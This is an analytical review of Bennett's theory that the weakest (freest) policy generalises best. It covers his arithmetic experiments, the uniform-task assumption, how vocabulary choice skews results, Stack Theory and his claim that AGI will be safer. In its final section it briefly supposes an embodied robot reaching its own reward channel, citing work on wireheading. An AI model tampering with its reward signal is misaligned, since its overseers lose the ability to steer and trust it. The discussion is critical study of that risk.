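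This explanation is plausible for brains and for languages that people invented, but it also gives their users a reason to keep preferring short hypotheses. Bennett does not dispute that shortness predicts success, only that it causes it. He applies similar reasoning to neural networks in *Are Flat Minima an Illusion?* (2026). Networks tend to generalise better if small changes to their weights hardly affect their errors, but one can rewrite a network to be a hundred times more sensitive to such changes without altering any of its predictions.

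### The arithmetic experiments

Bennett compared the weakest and shortest hypotheses on binary addition and multiplication. Each example was a string of eight bits, four for the two input numbers and four for the answer. For instance, 10110101 could represent 2 + 3 = 5. There are 16 possible inputs, so 16 of the 256 possible strings are correct for each operation. Hypotheses were formulas built from the eight bits with "and", "or" and "not".

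In each trial, the program picked one of the eight positions and removed that bit from all 16 correct strings. It also drew a random sample of the complete strings. It constructed the weakest hypothesis and the shortest one from these examples, then used each to fill in the missing bits. A hypothesis succeeded if it recovered exactly the 16 correct strings. Bennett ran between 75 and 256 trials for each sample size.

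| Operation | Examples given | Weakest succeeded | Shortest succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 6 | 11% | 10% |
| Addition | 10 | 27% | 13% |
| Addition | 14 | 68% | 24% |
| Multiplication | 6 | 5% | 1% |
| Multiplication | 10 | 16% | 8% |
| Multiplication | 14 | 46% | 21% |

In every row, the weakest hypothesis succeeded at 1.1 to 5 times the rate of the shortest. In some later summaries, Bennett writes that it did better "by" 110% to 500%, which overstates the result, since 11% against 10% is an improvement of a tenth. The fivefold figure compares 5% with 1%, and in at most 256 trials 1% is two or three successes. The results with 14 examples are much more reliable.

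For addition, the table shows almost no advantage at 6 examples and a large one at 14. This is the opposite of the thesis's further claim that the advantage is greatest when examples are few.

Bennett also reports that, for addition with six examples, the weakest hypotheses recovered 75% of the correct strings on average and the shortest recovered 48%. But this measure does not count wrong strings, so a hypothesis that allowed every string would score 100%. The success rates are better evidence because they require an exact match.

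The experiment supports using weakness to choose hypotheses for two small arithmetic problems in one logical language. It is weaker evidence against AIXI, which averages the predictions of all programs rather than using only the shortest. Two arithmetic operations also don't show that the weakest hypothesis is best in general, and Bennett relies on a proof for that claim.

### The assumption that all tasks are equally likely

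The proof assumes a uniform distribution over tasks. Let $U$ be the set of statements that are not completions of any known input. Bennett gives the probability that a policy $\pi$ generalises as

$$\frac{2^{|U \cap E_\pi|}}{2^{|U|}}.$$

With the single input $\{a\}$, $U$ contains the empty statement, $\{b\}$, $\{c\}$ and $\{b,c\}$. The policy $\{b\}$ allows two of these, so the formula gives $2^2/2^4 = 1/4$. The policy $\{a,b\}$ allows none, which gives $2^0/2^4 = 1/16$. The weaker of two policies always gets at least as high a value.

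However, this formula measures only whether a policy allows every output that may later be required. Bennett's definition of a correct policy also requires that it allow no incorrect output, and with that condition the advantage disappears. Adding the input $\{c\}$ introduces two new outputs, $\{c\}$ and $\{b,c\}$. There are four possibilities: neither is correct, only $\{c\}$ is, only $\{b,c\}$ is, or both are. The policy $\{b\}$ works only in the third case and $\{a,b\}$ only in the first, so if the four are equally likely, each policy has a 1 in 4 chance of working.

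The same is true of any vocabulary. For fixed inputs, a policy allows exactly one set of outputs, so it is correct for exactly one of the possible tasks with those inputs. Every policy that fits the known examples therefore has the same chance of fitting a larger task chosen uniformly at random. Machine learning theorists call results like this "no free lunch" theorems. If all futures are equally likely, past data give no reason to prefer one way of extending them over another.

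In *Why the Third Axis Is Freedom*, Bennett (2026) writes that he has since "repaired and restated" the result. He has also renamed weakness "freedom", because people hated the old name. The 2026 version makes the assumption explicit. Each unfamiliar situation requires one or more outputs, every non-empty set of outputs is equally likely to be required, and a policy succeeds if it has ruled out none of the required outputs. With four possible outputs, there are 15 such sets. A policy that allows three outputs can meet 7 of these requirements, and a policy that allows only one can meet 1.

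A policy that allows all four meets every demand, because this test "does not penalise extra unseen outputs". That suits an image generator that should be able to draw any breed of dog. It is much less suitable for a surgical robot, because what the robot won't do in an unfamiliar situation may matter more than what it can do.

Even with this test, the ranking depends on how demands are distributed. Suppose there are three unfamiliar situations with eight possible outputs each. One policy allows 1, 1 and 8 outputs, and another allows 3 in each. By Bennett's formula, their freedom is proportional to $1 \times 1 \times 255 = 255$ and $7 \times 7 \times 7 = 343$, so the even policy does better if every situation makes its own demand. But if all sets of demands across the three situations are equally likely, including sets with no demand in some of them, success depends on the total number of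 permitted outputs. The uneven policy has 10 and the even one 9, so the uneven policy is twice as likely to succeed. Bennett notes that pooling demands in this way can reverse the order.

Bennett argues for treating tasks equally because any other distribution would imply that the environment "prefers" some goals, and he takes the environment to be impartial. But impartiality depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Treating "blue" and "not blue" equally gives blue a probability of 1/2, while treating blue, red and yellow equally gives it 1/3. His thesis also weakens the argument. He says there that change destroys whatever does not preserve itself, and he derives all goals from this "cosmic ought". If the world selects for survival, tasks that help things survive should be more common than others.

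The uniform distribution is therefore a prior in the same sense as AIXI's, and any defence of it has to be specific to the tasks at hand.

A more recent experiment shows how much depends on those tasks. Bennett trained small generative networks on data in which some of 12 outputs were far more common than others, then tested them on data in which all 12 were equally common. He selected networks from the same trained pool in two ways. One was to take the network that scored best on data like the training set, and the other was to take a network with high freedom from among those that scored almost as well. Given eight attempts, the networks chosen for freedom produced the right output 38.9% of the time, against 31.7% for the others, and they did better in 29 of 30 trials.

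Bennett acknowledges that the test favours a broad repertoire by design, and that the freedom method had access to unlabelled test cases that the other method did not. He also notes that the freedom method tended to choose networks trained under different settings. When he compared networks with identical settings, the gain shrank to 0.6 percentage points, though it remained positive on average in all 30 trials.

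### An upper bound on intelligence

Choosing the weakest policy gives the best result available within one vocabulary. Bennett then compares vocabularies by their utility for a task, which is the weakness of the weakest correct policy minus the number of correct outputs:

$$\epsilon = \max_{\pi}\big(|E_\pi| - |O|\big).$$

In the example with the input $\{a\}$, the weakest correct policy has four completions and the task has two correct outputs, so the utility is $4 - 2 = 2$. Proposition 1 gives his upper bound on intelligence. For a task that can be described in many vocabularies, the most intelligent combination is the vocabulary with the highest utility and the weakest correct policy in that vocabulary.

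Utility is highest when the vocabulary contains every fact. Four states give 16 facts, which form 942 statements instead of eight. The 256 states of the arithmetic experiments would give $2^{256}$ facts, or about $10^{77}$. Bennett accepts that the bound is unattainable in practice, because every system we can build has a finite vocabulary, and a very large one could make tasks intractable anyway.

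The proof of the bound relies on the 2023 result, so it needs the same assumption about future demands. The bound also covers a narrower problem than AIXI's. Bennett leaves out reward, and his learner receives the same examples whatever it does, so it never has to explore. AIXI does have to explore, and its choice of universal Turing machine (UTM) does the most harm there. The upper bound therefore does not apply to agents that must choose what to learn.

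### Whether the vocabulary replaces the Turing machine

Bennett rejected AIXI's claim to optimality because it depended on an arbitrary universal Turing machine. His own measure depends on the vocabulary, and small changes to the vocabulary can have large effects.

If the body with facts $a$, $b$ and $c$ gains a fact $d$ that is true in all four states, every statement can appear with or without $d$, even though $d$ does not distinguish any state from another. The policy $\{b\}$ then has eight completions instead of four, and there are four correct outputs instead of two, so the utility doubles to 4. Bennett concedes that utility can rise in this way without any improvement in the policies.

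A new fact can also change which of two policies is weaker. If the house gets a frost sensor, and frost occurs in states 1 and 2, snow can be combined with any selection from the door, the window and frost, so the policy "snow" has eight completions. The policy "door locked, window shut" gains only two, for a total of seven. Both policies still fit what the learner knows, but "snow" is now weaker, so a learner that follows Bennett's rule will stop locking the door, even though the sensor provides no information about burglars.

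Two statements with the same truth conditions can differ in weakness, although Bennett describes weakness as a property of function and simplicity as a property of form. If the body with $a$, $b$ and $c$ gains the fact $x = \{1,2\}$, then $\{x\}$ is true in exactly the same states as $\{a,b\}$. But $\{x\}$ has eight completions and $\{a,b\}$ has four, so the condition counts as weaker when it is written as one fact instead of two.

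His best answer is that the vocabulary consists of the distinctions a physical body can make. These are facts about the body, so nobody chooses them the way a theorist chooses a UTM. A thermostat that cannot detect frost, for example, does not have frost in its vocabulary. This answers the charge of arbitrariness for a single body whose relevant distinctions people agree on.

The formal model does not help to compare two bodies. Bennett and colleagues say that no two organisms have the same vocabulary, because if they did, they would be the same body. Yet in 2026 Bennett writes that changing the language changes the value of freedom, so comparisons require one fixed language. Ranking a robot against a rat would require choosing a common language for both, and that choice could determine which ranks higher. Utility was supposed to allow comparisons across vocabularies, but a fact that is always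 true can double the utility.

Researchers face the same choice even with a single kind of machine, such as language models. Every language model gives each possible token at least a tiny probability, so under a strict count they all allow every output and have equal freedom. Bennett accepts that a researcher must first decide which outputs count as allowed, for example by setting a minimum probability, and that this decision affects the result.

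The full vocabulary of all facts would remove the choice. In the house example, it also restores the sensible order, with 48,964 completions for "door locked, window shut" and 32,768 for "snow". But no body has that vocabulary, and someone must decide what the states are before anyone can count completions in it.

### Stack Theory

In the thesis, Bennett develops these ideas into what he calls Stack Theory. A Python program runs on an interpreter written in C, which runs as machine code on a processor. Bennett extends this stack downwards, treating hardware as one more layer that the laws of physics interpret. There may be further layers below physics, and nobody can know whether the stack has a bottom, so he looks for claims that hold either way.

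The stack also extends upwards. When a body makes a statement true, it restricts what else can happen, and the statement's extension becomes the vocabulary of a narrower layer above. Cells form organs in this way, and organs form a person. Software is then a state of hardware, much as a person is a state of organs, and the separation between software and hardware that Bennett objected to is just one of many steps between layers.

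Bennett draws a practical conclusion from this, the "Law of the Stack", which holds that a system can adapt well at high levels only if its lower levels can adapt too. Living tissue adjusts at every level down to the cell, while an AI system learns in software on a chip that never changes. Bennett compares such a system to an inflexible bureaucracy that adapts only from the top down. Low-level adaptation also has drawbacks. For example, Thompson's evolved circuit relied on the physics of its chip and became unreliable when the chip warmed up.

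Bennett anticipates the objection that his theory is itself a description somebody chose. He agrees that it is "still an abstraction", but replies that some claims are so weak that they are true of everything. This defends his starting point well, since it is hard to imagine a world in which nothing differs from anything else. It does not defend the claim that future demands are uniform, or the decision to measure a policy by counting its completions. Both are strong assumptions, and the conclusions about intelligence depend on them.

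There is little independent assessment of the theory. The paper on computational dualism won an award at a 2024 conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), and Bennett's thesis passed without corrections. Bennett quotes two anonymous examiners, one of whom calls the work "a foundational advance". He chose the quotations himself, and neither covers the distribution of tasks or the choice of vocabulary.

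### The claim that AGI will be safer

Bennett ends his paper on computational dualism by saying that his results suggest AGI "will be safer, but more limited, than has been theorised". His reasons are that physical embodiment severely limits what a system can do and that existing research on the risks of AGI is based on computational dualism.

The claim that AGI will be more limited has some support. A finite body can make only finitely many distinctions, and the thesis supports this with the Bekenstein bound, a physical limit on how much information a bounded region can contain. But this limit applies to people too. Knowing that no machine can reach an upper bound is not enough to work out how far below it machines will stay, or how humans compare. AIXI is uncomputable, so researchers who used it to think about risk already knew that no machine could match it.

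The theory doesn't derive the claim about safety. It doesn't define harm or prove anything about what a system below the bound would do. As an example of research based on dualism, Bennett cites a 2022 paper by Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne on wireheading by advanced agents. But a robot that is part of the world can reach its reward channel at least as easily as an agent outside the world, and doesn't have to be the best possible learner to do so.

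The preference for weak policies could make a system less safe. A policy that rules out as little as its examples permit will allow many actions in situations the examples did not cover. Designers can mark harmful outputs as incorrect, but only for inputs they have thought of.

The thesis takes a different approach to safety, based on how groups form norms. Bennett argues that members of a group can act together if there is a policy weak enough for all of them to share. If there is none, some members stop serving the group, as cancer cells stop serving the body. He concludes that designers should constrain systems as loosely as their function allows. He also claims to refute the strong form of the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal. But if no single policy can satisfy the goals of both people and a machine, making the machine better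 at finding weak policies will not produce one that does.
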